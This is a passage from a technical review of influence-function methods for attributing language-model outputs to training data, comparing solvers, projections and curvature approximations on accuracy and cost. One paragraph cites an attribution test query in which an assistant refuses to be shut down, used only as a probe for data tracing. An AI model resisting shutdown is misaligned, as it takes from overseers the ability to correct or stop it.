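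ASTRA beat plain EK-FAC in almost every setting. Its scores from a single model often reached an LDS of around 0.5, and averaging scores across several trained models often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain was on ResNet-9, where the averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. That gap is a poor guide to ASTRA's gain on a language model, because EK-FAC needs two additional assumptions for convolutional layers, which transformers don't usually have.

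ASTRA was also easier to tune than LiSSA. In all four settings where Wang and colleagues compared learning curves, a step size of 0.01 worked best for ASTRA, while the best value for LiSSA ranged from 0.01 to 1. ASTRA usually converged within 200 iterations. The solution converged first in high-curvature directions, and the LDS kept rising as it converged in low-curvature ones.

A more accurate solver can't correct errors in the influence formula. On one set of clothing images, much of ASTRA's advantage appeared only after averaging over several models, which suggests that training randomness was the main limit there. Wang and colleagues also used ASTRA inside SOURCE, a method that models the training run as a few segments and so doesn't assume that training has converged. The ASTRA version again beat the EK-FAC version in most settings.

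The additional computation depends on the number of queries. On GPT-2, ASTRA runs 300 iterations of 16 sequences for each query, a total of 4,800 sequences, which is slightly more than the whole fine-tuning set. In a search through a pretraining corpus, this is a tiny fraction of the computation needed for the training gradients. But query batching lets hundreds of queries share those gradients, while each query still needs its own ASTRA run.

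### Inverting the curvature in a smaller space

Projection methods reduce the size of the problem by multiplying every gradient by a matrix $R$ with far fewer columns than the model has parameters. The score keeps its form:

$$\mathcal I(z_m)=\tilde g_q^\top(\tilde G+\lambda I)^{-1}\tilde g_m,\qquad \tilde g=R^\top g,\qquad \tilde G=R^\top G R$$

If the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors, this is exactly the influence score of a model whose parameters can change only along those columns. The formula still has an inverse Hessian, but the matrix is small enough to invert directly. The shortened training gradients are also small enough to store, so new queries don't require recomputing them.

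The methods differ in which directions they keep. *Arnoldi iteration* keeps those with the highest curvature. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it repeatedly by the Hessian and makes each result perpendicular to the earlier ones. Restricting the Hessian to the span of these vectors gives a small matrix, whose eigenvectors approximate the directions of highest curvature. This is done once per model and takes one Hessian-vector product per vector. Each query then needs only a projection onto the kept directions and a division by the curvature along each.

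Its weakness is that it discards the flat directions. In the two-parameter example with damping of 10, keeping only the steep direction gives A a score of 0.018 and B 0.0009, but the full calculation puts B ahead. Wang and colleagues raise the concern that some projection methods lose flat directions.

*TRAK* (tracing with the randomly-projected after kernel) chooses its directions at random instead. According to *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026), TRAK first treats the model's output as a linear function of the parameters. It then projects the gradients, reweights them by the inverse of their covariance matrix, and averages the scores over models trained on random subsets of the data. The averaging is impractical for a large pretrained model because each subset requires a separate training run.

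Random projection roughly preserves dot products, but it mixes steep and flat directions. Projecting the two-parameter example onto the single direction (1, 1) leaves one curvature value of 50.5, the average of 100 and 1. Both scores are then divided by the same number, so A still scores higher, as it does with the dot product. More dimensions preserve more of the difference in curvature, but they can also make the estimates worse. Wang and colleagues tried eight projection sizes between 128 and 20,480 for TRAK on ResNet-9, and 512 worked best. One possible reason is that they had only 3,072 training images, and a covariance matrix with more dimensions than examples is singular.

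*LoGra* makes the projection itself cheaper by shrinking the two sides of each layer's gradient separately. A sequence's gradient is a sum of outer products $a_t\delta_t^\top$, so the projected gradient is

$$\tilde D=\sum_t\big(R_{\text{in}}^\top a_t\big)\big(R_{\text{out}}^\top\delta_t\big)^\top$$

Projecting with $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ avoids forming the full gradient. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix in GPT-2, shrinking each side by a factor of eight reduces the gradient from 2.4 million numbers to 36,864. A single projection matrix for the same reduction would need 87 billion entries, while $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ have about 1.25 million in total. *TrackStar* projects gradients in a similar way and also corrects for the optimiser's scaling of each parameter. Sindlinger and colleagues apply K-FAC to the projected gradients.

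The sizes of the stored gradients and the curvature matrix still limit how many dimensions LoGra can keep. Shrinking each side by a factor of four instead of eight makes the gradients four times as large and the curvature matrix sixteen times as large, about 87 gigabytes for this one layer. According to Kreer and colleagues, TrackStar's stored gradients take up to 87 terabytes for a large web corpus.

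### LoRIF's storage and accuracy

*LoRIF* compresses LoGra's output twice. First, it approximates each projected gradient by a low-rank matrix. With rank 1, the 96 by 384 gradient in the example becomes two vectors with 480 numbers in total. Then it finds the $r$ directions in which the training gradients are largest overall, $v_1,\dots,v_r$, with curvatures $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_r$, and corrects only those:

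$$\mathcal I(z_m)\approx\frac1\lambda\Big[\tilde g_q^\top\tilde g_m-\sum_{k=1}^{r}\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_k+\lambda}\,(v_k^\top\tilde g_q)(v_k^\top\tilde g_m)\Big]$$

LoRIF's score starts as a dot product in the projected space, then loses most of the contribution from steep directions. LoRIF keeps the remaining directions, which Arnoldi iteration drops, and treats their curvature as zero. If no directions are corrected, the score is just the dot product. With damping of 10 and only the steep direction corrected, A scores 0.028 and B scores 0.101, which is close to the full result.

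The table gives the results for GPT-2 small with about 233,000 training examples and 487 queries. The time covers loading the stored gradients and scoring all the queries. EK-FAC recomputes the training gradients instead of storing them.

| Method | LDS | Storage | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| Projected dot product | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
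| LoGra, large | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, large | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGra, medium | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, medium | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| LoGra, small | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 seconds |
| LoRIF, small | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 seconds |

LoRIF gets about the same accuracy as the medium and small versions of LoGra with roughly a ninth of the storage. EK-FAC is still the most accurate, but its running time makes it a poor choice for running many queries on the same data. For a fixed amount of storage, *LoRIF* found that more projected dimensions helped more than a higher rank for each gradient.

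The paper also includes a leave-one-out test with 1,024 training examples. It compared the scores with the effects of removing 50 individual examples, averaged over 50 pairs of training runs. The Spearman correlation was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra.

Retraining larger models takes too much compute, so the test for them was a *tail-patch score*, which measures how much the probability of the query's completion rises after one additional training step on the top-ranked examples. On OLMo-3, with 7 billion parameters, LoRIF scored 0.99% with 647 GiB of storage and LoGra scored 0.55% with 1,639 GiB. On Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, LoRIF scored 0.39% and LoGra 0.18%, and LoRIF again used less storage. For both models, a language model judge also rated LoRIF's top result as more relevant on average than LoGra's.

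These large-model results are weaker evidence than the LDS results. The effect of one training step is a poor guide to the outcome of retraining, and an example can be relevant to the query without influencing the output. LoRIF also still has to compute a gradient once for every training example, and its large-scale tests used fine-tuning data rather than a pretraining corpus.

### DataInf's closed form

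DataInf avoids both solvers and projections by changing the order of two operations. The curvature matrix is an average over training examples, and the influence formula inverts that average. DataInf inverts each example's own damped matrix and averages the results. For one layer with gradients $g_i$, this gives

$$\Big(\frac1N\sum_i g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\approx\;\frac1N\sum_i\big(g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}=\frac1{N\lambda}\sum_i\Big(I-\frac{g_ig_i^\top}{\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2}\Big)$$

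The last expression is exact because $g_ig_i^\top$ has rank one. Applying the expression to a query takes one dot product per training gradient and doesn't require storing or inverting a matrix.

Swapping the order of averaging and inversion causes no error if all the gradients have the same length and lie along the same line, but it can remove most of the curvature correction if they point in different directions. Suppose each gradient points along one of $d$ perpendicular directions, the average curvature along every direction is 9, and the damping is 1. The correct inverse multiplies each gradient component by 0.1, where a multiplier of 1 would mean no correction. DataInf also multiplies by 0.1 when $d=1$, but by 0.53 when $d=2$ and by 0.999 when $d=1{,}000$.

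This is why DataInf suits small adapter layers better than full weight matrices. *LoRIF* notes that DataInf's experiments focused on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains two thin matrices beside each one. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. Its gradients can vary in fewer directions and are small enough to store for every example. But 65,536 is still far more than 1,000, so the approximation depends on the gradients sharing a small number of directions.

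### Sampling parameters near the trained model

Kreer and colleagues call their Bayesian influence functions "Hessian-free". These functions account for curvature by sampling instead of inverting a matrix. Wang and colleagues note that other researchers use the same term for the gradient dot product, which ignores curvature. Kreer and colleagues also class TRAK as Hessian-free, even though it uses an inverse covariance matrix in place of an inverse Hessian.

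Their method replaces the single trained model with a cloud of similar ones. The probability of each set of parameters is

$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2\Big)$$

so the cloud favours low training loss and stays near the trained parameters $\theta^s$. Giving example $z_m$ extra weight shifts the cloud towards parameters where that example's loss is low. If the query's loss is low there too, the query's average loss falls. The rate at which it falls is exactly the covariance of the two losses:

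$$\mathcal I(z_m)=\operatorname{Cov}_{\theta\sim p}\big(L(z_m,\theta),\,L_q(\theta)\big)$$

The covariance depends on the curvature because the cloud is narrow in steep directions and wide in flat ones. With curvatures of 100 and 1 and no pull towards $\theta^s$, the variances are 0.01 and 1. If the losses change linearly, the covariances for A and B are 0.12 and 1.001, the same as their undamped influence scores. Kreer and colleagues show that, in general, the first term of the covariance is an influence score damped by $\gamma$. Later terms account for how the losses bend, which an ordinary influence function leaves out.

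They draw the samples by starting at the trained parameters and taking many small training steps, adding random noise and a pull back towards the start at each step. At each sample, they run the model on all the training examples and queries of interest and record the losses. The method doesn't require a gradient for each training example. It also works with any differentiable layer, which they present as an advantage over EK-FAC. They say EK-FAC excludes attention, but it can handle the attention matrices too.

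Kreer and colleagues scored 400 training sequences against 18 queries on the Pythia models, a family of open language models in several sizes. With 2,000 samples, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models. Much of EK-FAC's time went into fitting the curvature on a subset of up to a million texts, and the fitted curvature took up 41 GiB for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The comparison would be very different for a search through a large corpus, because scoring a million training sequences with 2,000 samples takes two billion forward passes, while EK-FAC with query batching needs one gradient per sequence.

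Accuracy depended on the type of model. On ResNet-9, the Bayesian method and EK-FAC had similar LDS values, though the Bayesian method did slightly better with small sets of training images and slightly worse with large ones. Both beat gradient similarity and a version of TRAK that used one trained model. Their scores varied substantially between the five repetitions of the experiment, but rose and fell together.

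The Bayesian method did much worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned the 14-million-parameter model Pythia-14M on random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences. The Bayesian method's best LDS in a wide search over settings was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the gradient dot product. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling in language models and expect better samplers to close it. Sampling noise is a plausible cause. They used 1,200 samples, and even if these were independent, each estimated correlation would have a standard error of about 0.03. Consecutive samples resemble each other, so the real error is probably larger, and many training examples may have correlations too small to detect.

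Kreer and colleagues also looked at individual results on Pythia-2.8B, using a query from Grosse and colleagues in which an assistant answers that its objective function is to help people. Neither method's three most influential sequences were easy to interpret. The Bayesian method mostly picked sequences that shared tokens with the answer, such as full stops, or "service" where the answer had "services" and "serving". Comparing single tokens worked better, linking "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". The weak results for whole sequences may be due more to the test than to the methods, because the set of only 400 sequences may not have included any with much influence on the answer.

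Repeating the EK-FAC calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results. Kreer and colleagues suspect that EK-FAC's randomly sampled labels caused this. They also ran EK-FAC in a memory-saving mode that stores its curvature values at low precision, which could have added to the variation. They don't report how large the differences were, but if none of the 400 sequences had much influence, even small errors could change which three ranked highest. They found the Bayesian method more consistent across different settings.

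## How much accuracy is lost without the Hessian

On language models, the gradient dot product has done worse than Hessian-aware estimates in nearly every direct comparison, but the gap ranges from very large to almost nothing. Much of that variation is probably due to the reference each study compared its estimates against, the amount of damping, and how long the model was trained.

### Agreement with the PBRF

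Grosse and colleagues ran the first comparison on a large language model. They tested how closely the dot product, LiSSA and EK-FAC matched the PBRF, starting with networks small enough to optimise the PBRF until it converged. These were MLPs with two hidden layers, trained on two regression problems and on images of handwritten digits and clothing, and a ResNet-20 trained on small colour photographs. For each measurement, they picked a test example, used each method to estimate how 500 random training examples influenced its loss, and calculated the Pearson correlation between those estimates and the PBRF. They averaged the correlations over ten test examples, then ran a similar test with five queries on a language model with 810 million parameters.

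In every task, including language modeling, EK-FAC and LiSSA had higher correlations than the dot product. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA. It was also orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries to score, even counting the time to fit the curvature.

The PBRF favours Hessian-aware methods because it penalises changes to the model's predictions on the rest of the training data, which the dot product does not account for. The dot product's lower correlation with the PBRF means that this penalty has a real effect on how the trained model adjusts to an example. The correlation does not establish which score would better predict the result of retraining.

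The two methods also rank very different texts highest. Grosse and colleagues used both to score 100,000 random training sequences on the 810-million-parameter model. One query had the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" and the completion "the Consumer Price Index". EK-FAC's top result was an article on Social Security payments that mentions a version of this index as the measure of inflation. The dot product's top result was a glossary of used-car terms such as "salvage title". Of each method's top 50 sequences, 36 from EK-FAC and 10 from the dot product contained "inflation", "measure" or "consumer price index".

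For a second query, in which an assistant refuses to be shut down, the dot product's top result was instructions for a craft project. EK-FAC's top result was hardly more informative. It was a talk about the 300 Spartans that shares the phrase "as long as possible" with the assistant's answer. On this fairly small model, therefore, the Hessian mainly helped to find shared wording. A keyword search could do that without gradients, so the keyword counts are weaker evidence of accuracy than the correlations with the PBRF.

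### Agreement with conjugate gradient

Bao and colleagues compared more methods, using a small GPT-NeoX transformer that they trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They analysed about 1.6 million of the model's parameters. They used ten test passages as queries and drew 500 training sequences as candidates for each. They used conjugate gradient as the reference and set damping to 0.0001 for every method that solves the damped influence formula.

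The table gives average correlations with the reference. The time per query covers all 500 candidates.

| Method | Spearman | Pearson | One-time preparation | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | reference | reference | none | 914 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.612 | 0.646 | 1.17 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | 0.632 | none | 1.25 hours |
| Gradient dot product | 0.219 | 0.238 | none | 5.8 seconds |
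| Gradient CKA | 0.184 | 0.173 | none | 6.4 seconds |
| Arnoldi iteration | 0.071 | 0.043 | 3.35 hours | 235 seconds |
| TRAK | 0.013 | 0.019 | 18.6 hours | 0.05 seconds |

EK-FAC limited to the MLP layers had a Spearman correlation of 0.523. *Gradient CKA* applies centred kernel alignment, a measure designed to compare networks' internal representations, to gradients. The score's numerator is a squared norm, so the score is never negative and cannot separate examples that help from those that hurt.

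The gap between EK-FAC and the dot product is much larger than the standard deviation across queries, which was 0.09 for EK-FAC and 0.07 for the dot product. If the scores were normally distributed, these correlations would mean that EK-FAC's top 50 included about 21 of the reference's top 50 candidates, compared with about 9 for the dot product and 5 for a random ranking.

These figures measure solver accuracy, because conjugate gradient solves the same damped formula that EK-FAC and LiSSA approximate. The comparison is therefore unfair to methods designed to estimate something else. TRAK is designed to predict the results of retraining, and Bao and colleagues ran it on ten new models, each trained on a random half of the data. There is little reason to expect its scores to match scores based on the curvature around one trained model, so its 0.013 is not evidence that it predicts retraining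 badly. Arnoldi iteration does approximate the same formula, but here it kept only 20 directions.

Bao and colleagues computed the reference by running conjugate gradient on batches of 32 sequences, although the method needs the same matrix at every step. The resulting noise may have lowered every correlation in the table. They ran LiSSA for at most 10,000 steps with a step size of 0.001. By the rule from Wang and colleagues, stopping there acts like adding damping of about 0.1, a thousand times the intended amount. LiSSA therefore solved a more heavily damped problem than the reference did, which could explain why it ranked candidates less accurately than EK-FAC.

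Running all ten queries took about a minute with the dot product, 71 minutes with EK-FAC, two and a half hours with conjugate gradient and twelve and a half hours with LiSSA. Nearly all of EK-FAC's time went into fitting the curvature. Its time per query was slightly shorter than the dot product's, probably because of the implementation, since both methods need the same 500 training gradients.

### Fact tracing with different amounts of damping

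More damping would have made the reference resemble a dot product more closely, so the dot product's 0.219 holds only for this model with damping of 0.0001. In a second experiment, Bao and colleagues varied the damping and checked how well each method found sentences that state a known fact. They used BLOOMZ-560m, a 560-million-parameter model made by fine-tuning BLOOM-560m on many tasks.

The goal was to trace the fine-tuned model's answers to pretraining data, which requires the *two-stage* version of the influence score. Extra weight on a pretraining example moves the pretrained parameters and, through them, the fine-tuned ones, so each stage contributes an inverse curvature matrix:

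$$\mathcal{I}(z_m)=g_q^\top\,(G_{\text{ft}}+\lambda_{\text{ft}}I)^{-1}\,(G_{\text{pt}}+\lambda_{\text{pt}}I)^{-1}\,g_m$$

Here $g_q$ is the query's gradient in the fine-tuned model, $g_m$ is the example's gradient in the pretrained model, and $G_{\text{ft}}$ and $G_{\text{pt}}$ are the Gauss-Newton Hessians of the two training losses. The method assumes that fine-tuning changes the parameters only a little, which looks reasonable in this case. Bao and colleagues found that the distance between the two models' weights was at most 8% of the length of the pretrained weight vector.

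Using two inverses makes the score more sensitive to curvature. If two directions have curvatures of 100 and 1 in both stages, then without damping, a single-stage score weights the flat direction 100 times as much as the steep one, and a two-stage score weights it 10,000 times as much. With very heavy damping, the two-stage score becomes a dot product between gradients from the two models.

The test questions asked for simple facts, such as where a person was born. For each question, the candidates were the sentences that state the fact, the 100 best matches from a BM25 keyword search, 100 random sentences with the same answer, and 100 other random sentences. Three trials of 200 questions measured how high the first sentence stating the fact ranked and how many such sentences reached the top ten.

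With damping of $10^{-8}$ or $10^{-6}$, the two-stage score did better on both measures than the keyword search, a comparison of the models' internal representations, the dot product, and a single-stage EK-FAC score that used only the fine-tuned model. At $10^{-4}$, the two-stage score, the single-stage score and the dot product gave fairly similar results, so fitting two Hessians for the two-stage score brought little benefit.

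A damping value of 0.0001 nearly erased the Hessian's advantage here, but with the same value in the Penn Treebank test, EK-FAC did far better than the dot product. So a damping value that is light for one model can be heavy for another. Basing the damping on each layer's average curvature, as Grosse and colleagues do, is a sensible precaution.

Even the best version missed many sources, perhaps partly because BLOOMZ-560m did not know many of the facts. The correct answer was among its top three for only 46% of questions in this format. If a model never learned a fact, there may be no influential sentence to find.

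Bao and colleagues also tried the two-stage score on dolly-v2-3b, a fine-tuned model with about three billion parameters. When asked where fortune cookies originated, the model answered China. The Wikipedia article that the method rated most influential says the cookies are not a Chinese tradition and describes a similar cookie from 19th-century Kyoto. The article is relevant but contradicts the model's answer. Its relevance is also weak evidence for the method, because the researchers had already narrowed the candidates to texts similar in meaning to the query.

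### Agreement with retraining

Matching the formula is useful only if the formula predicts something researchers care about, such as the result of retraining. For language models, retraining experiments have given mixed results.

The largest gap is in the *LoRIF* results for GPT-2, where LoGra's LDS was more than five times that of a dot product using the same amount of storage. But on Pythia-14M, Kreer and colleagues found that the dot product came close to EK-FAC in accuracy.

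In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) compared EK-FAC, K-FAC, the dot product at the final checkpoint and several methods that compress gradients. They used two retraining tests on a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The first was the LDS, with 100 random halves of the training data. For the second, they added up each training example's scores over 50 validation passages, removed between 50 and 300 of the highest-scoring examples, retrained with five random seeds, and measured how much worse the model predicted those passages. EK-FAC did best among the methods that can scale to models with billions of parameters.

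They also tested whether methods that agree with EK-FAC predict retraining better. Across 28 methods and settings, the LDS had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with how well each method recovered EK-FAC's top 20 examples, and 0.84 with agreement over the whole ranking. This makes solver tests like the one by Bao and colleagues more meaningful, because methods that more closely matched a curvature-based ranking also tended to predict retraining better. But all 28 results come from one small model, and 25 are for compressed methods at different storage sizes, so the correlation may mostly reflect how much information each method lost through compression.

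Reports from other fine-tuning experiments are also mixed. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) found that the identity matrix often matched EK-FAC. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite *Bergson*, an open-source library for data attribution (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), as evidence that K-FAC or EK-FAC agrees better with leave-one-out effects than TrackStar, which uses a rougher estimate of curvature.

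The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. Suppose two runs of gradient descent differ only in a small extra weight $\epsilon$ on example $z_m$. If the loss is roughly quadratic, the difference between their parameters, $d_t$, changes at each step by

$$d_{t+1}=d_t-\eta\,\big(H d_t+\epsilon\, g_m\big)$$

This is LiSSA's recursion without the damping, and with the training example's gradient replacing the query's. Training for $T$ steps therefore acts roughly like damping of $1/(\eta T)$. In the earlier table of LiSSA scores, example A scored higher than example B after one step, as it does with the dot product, but B scored higher after ten. If we treat each row as a training run of that length, the dot product ranks the two examples correctly for the shortest run.

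Curvature may therefore have little effect in a short fine-tuning run with a small learning rate, in which case the dot product would be close to the correct answer. The effect of curvature has more time to build up in a long run. But this argument assumes plain gradient descent, and the experiments above differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

### Finding the sentences that taught a construction

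Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution to pretraining data. They trained GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models on the same data without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction. One construction was reflexive pronouns, where the model should prefer "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". In the largest models, removing the reflexive sentences cut accuracy from 75% to 50%, the level of random guessing. This is good evidence that these models had learned the construction from those sentences.

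The researchers then selected test pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each pair, they scored five million training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten contained the construction. K-FAC was best on all four constructions they tested. In a similar test with facts, TrackStar was best and K-FAC came close. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

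All three methods compressed the gradients by random projection and scaled them to length one, so gradient size cannot explain why gradient similarity did worse. The results are also evidence against the equal-curvature approximation that *An Isotropic Approach* defends, although these models were small.

Correcting for curvature did not make the rankings reliable. The best scores were 86% for sentences with "there" and a quantifier, such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives and 35% for facts. BM25, which uses no gradients, scored 100% on reflexives because the relevant sentences contain words from a small set, such as "himself". It matched the best influence method on one other construction and did worse on everything else.

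A sentence without the construction is not necessarily a mistake, either, because one like "The boy hurt his knee" might also help a model learn to match pronouns to nouns. The retraining shows that the removed sentences as a group taught the construction, but not how much each one contributed. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained each model with only one random seed, so some of the smaller differences between methods could be due to chance.

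### When the dot product is good enough

The dot product saves the largest share of the time in small searches like the Penn Treebank test, where fitting the curvature took far longer than scoring the candidates. It saves a much smaller share in a search through a pretraining corpus, because both methods need a gradient for every candidate. Grosse and colleagues searched at least ten million sequences. Fitting EK-FAC on 100,000 sequences would take two passes, or 200,000 gradient computations, which is at most 2% of the number needed for that search. At that scale, the extra memory for the curvature is a bigger drawback than the extra computation.

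Shortlisting candidates with the dot product and then rescoring them with EK-FAC makes little sense. Most of the computation goes into the candidates' gradients, which the dot product already requires. The shortlist would also omit many examples that EK-FAC would have ranked highly.

Storage remains a problem without the Hessian, since a single gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 62 gigabytes at half precision. Heo and colleagues' method, EOGP, uses curvature to shrink the gradients. It rescales each gradient using EK-FAC and keeps only the directions in which the rescaled training gradients are largest. It then stores the sign of each component along those directions, plus one number per weight matrix for the components' average size. With 2,048 components per weight matrix, a training example takes up about 116 kilobytes. The method also needs 481 gigabytes of matrices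 shared across examples for a model of this size, so it is worth using only with a large number of examples.

In the GPT-2 test, EOGP with 96 kilobytes per example had a higher LDS than any other compression method with 1,536 kilobytes. For the 32-billion-parameter model, EOGP took about a quarter of a second to process and save an example, slightly less than LoGra. A Hessian approximation can therefore reduce the storage and time needed for attribution when many queries share the same training data.

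The dot product is a reasonable choice for a few queries on a small dataset, especially after a short fine-tuning run. It also suits work where retraining will check the result, such as choosing a batch of examples to remove, because a poor ranking then wastes some computation but doesn't lead to a false conclusion. It is a poor choice for explaining a pretrained model's output from the few highest-ranked texts, where it put the used-car glossary and the craft project first.

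A researcher who is unsure whether the Hessian is worth computing can score a few hundred candidate training examples with and without it. If the rankings differ, the choice of method will affect the conclusions, and the evidence so far favours the Hessian-aware ranking. If the rankings are nearly the same, the damping may be too heavy, so it is worth repeating the comparison with less damping before settling for the dot product.

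## Which step of the Hessian approximation costs the most accuracy

EK-FAC combines several approximations, and comparing it with the gradient dot product doesn't show which of them reduces accuracy the most. Hong and colleagues applied them one at a time, starting from the exact Hessian. They replaced it with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, dropped the terms linking different layers, and then switched to EK-FAC and then K-FAC. The switch from EK-FAC to K-FAC usually added the most curvature error, but the largest drops in LDS often came from earlier steps.

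### When each approximation is exact

Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$ discards $R$, the part that comes from the curvature of the network's outputs. $R$ is close to zero if the predictions are nearly perfect or the network is very wide. If the activation function is piecewise linear, like ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero, $R$ is zero within each layer and nonzero only between layers. For example, in the two-weight network $u=w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$, changing only one weight changes the output linearly except at the kink, so the second derivative with respect to that weight is zero. The mixed derivative with respect to both weights equals $x$ whenever $w_1x$ is positive. With these activations, a method that already drops the links between layers loses no further accuracy by using $G$.

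Dropping those links is exact if they are already zero. The link between layers $i$ and $j$ is

$$G_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_k \mathbf{J}_i(x_k)^\top H^{(u)}_k\,\mathbf{J}_j(x_k)$$

where $\mathbf{J}_i$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to layer $i$'s parameters. The link is large when changes to the two layers have similar effects on the outputs. According to an older analysis that Hong and colleagues cite, the links shrink during training with the loss that language models use, because it multiplies them by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is a predicted probability. But in the Gauss-Newton Hessian, $H^{(u)}$ also multiplies the blocks within layers, so confident predictions don't by themselves make the links relatively smaller.

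The theory about large numbers of output classes is also weaker support than it seems for ignoring the Hessian entries that link different layers. In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025), the plots for networks with one hidden layer show blocks within the hidden layer's Hessian and within the output layer's. Those blocks are smaller than a layer, so the plots don't show whether the entries linking the two layers disappear.

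K-FAC is exact within a layer if the layer's activations are independent of its output gradients. This holds in a deep linear network with a squared-error loss, where neither the derivatives of the outputs nor the curvature of the loss depends on the input. With a language model's loss, the curvature depends on the predictions, so K-FAC would have some error even in a linear network. EK-FAC is exact under the weaker condition that the eigenvectors of the layer's true curvature block match the directions K-FAC builds from pairs of eigenvectors.

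### An experiment with small digit classifiers

Hong and colleagues trained MLPs on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. The networks had roughly 1,200 to 9,600 parameters, few enough to compute the exact Hessian. They used tanh, a smooth activation function, so that $R$ would be nonzero within layers as well as between them. They varied the number of passes through the data, the depth, and the width (the number of units in each hidden layer). They calculated the LDS in each setting by training 50 models on each of 100 random halves of the data.

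Their curvature error measures how well an approximate inverse $\hat H^{-1}$ undoes the true Hessian, averaged over the training gradients $v_i$:

$$\text{error}=\frac1N\sum_i\frac{\lVert H\hat H^{-1}v_i-v_i\rVert^2}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}$$

Along a direction with true curvature $h$ and estimated curvature $\hat h$, the error is $(h/\hat h-1)^2$. An estimate five times too small gives an error of 16, while one five times too large gives 0.64. A few badly underestimated directions can therefore account for most of the total error.

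Hong and colleagues didn't use damping, because it would have reduced the differences between the matrices. They instead used a *pseudo-inverse*, which inverts every eigenvalue larger than 0.0001 in absolute value and sets the contribution of the others to zero. This removes the low-curvature directions that Wang and colleagues found essential. Hong and colleagues didn't test other thresholds, so it is unclear how much the results depend on this one.

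### Curvature error at each step

More accurate curvature estimates generally had a higher LDS. The exact Hessian scored highest and the Gauss-Newton Hessian nearly as high, followed by the approximation that treats each layer as a separate block, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The differences shrank as training went on and were larger in deeper networks.

The table shows how much of the total increase in curvature error, from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, comes from each of the four steps. Figures are percentages, rounded to whole numbers.

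| Depth | Width | Passes | To Gauss-Newton | To separate layers | To EK-FAC | To K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 30 | 60 |
| 8 | 16 | 100 | 3 | 13 | 27 | 58 |
| 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 0 | 8 | 51 | 41 |
| 1 | 16 | 100 | 0 | 7 | 29 | 65 |
| 4 | 16 | 100 | 0 | 9 | 39 | 52 |
| 1 | 32 | 100 | 1 | 20 | 9 | 70 |
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 4 | 22 | 39 | 35 |
| 1 | 128 | 100 | 9 | 20 | 26 | 45 |

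Moving from EK-FAC to K-FAC added the most error in six of the eight settings. In the other two, after 1,000 passes and in the network with 64 units, moving from exact layer blocks to EK-FAC added more. Together, these two steps account for 71% to 93% of the increase in error.

### LDS lost at each step

The losses in LDS follow a different pattern. A negative figure means that the LDS rose.

| Depth | Width | Passes | To Gauss-Newton | To separate layers | To EK-FAC | To K-FAC |
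|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 10 | 72 | 13 | −2 | 18 |
| 8 | 16 | 100 | 19 | 26 | 30 | 24 |
| 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 5 | 47 | 9 | 39 |
| 1 | 16 | 100 | 12 | 9 | 34 | 46 |
| 4 | 16 | 100 | 40 | 25 | 12 | 24 |
| 1 | 32 | 100 | 12 | 47 | 10 | 31 |
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 19 | 25 | 21 | 35 |
| 1 | 128 | 100 | 14 | 43 | 10 | 32 |

The figures must be shares of the total drop in LDS between the exact Hessian and K-FAC, because each row adds up to 100, apart from rounding. Hong and colleagues describe the first figure as a drop of about 72 percentage points. That can't be right, because the LDS would then have fallen by 1 in every setting.

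After 1,000 passes the methods had similar scores, so separating the layers accounts for 47% of a small gap. Shares of a small gap are also sensitive to noise. In the networks with a depth of 1, the share lost by separating the layers rose from 9% to 47% when the width doubled from 16 to 32, then fell to 25% when it doubled again. Small differences between rows probably mean little.

The move to K-FAC accounts for less than half of the lost influence accuracy, as measured by LDS, in each of the eight settings. Its average share is 31%, close to the 29% for separating the layers. The paper's abstract attributes most of the curvature error and most of the lost influence accuracy to K-FAC's curvature values, but these figures don't support the claim about influence accuracy.

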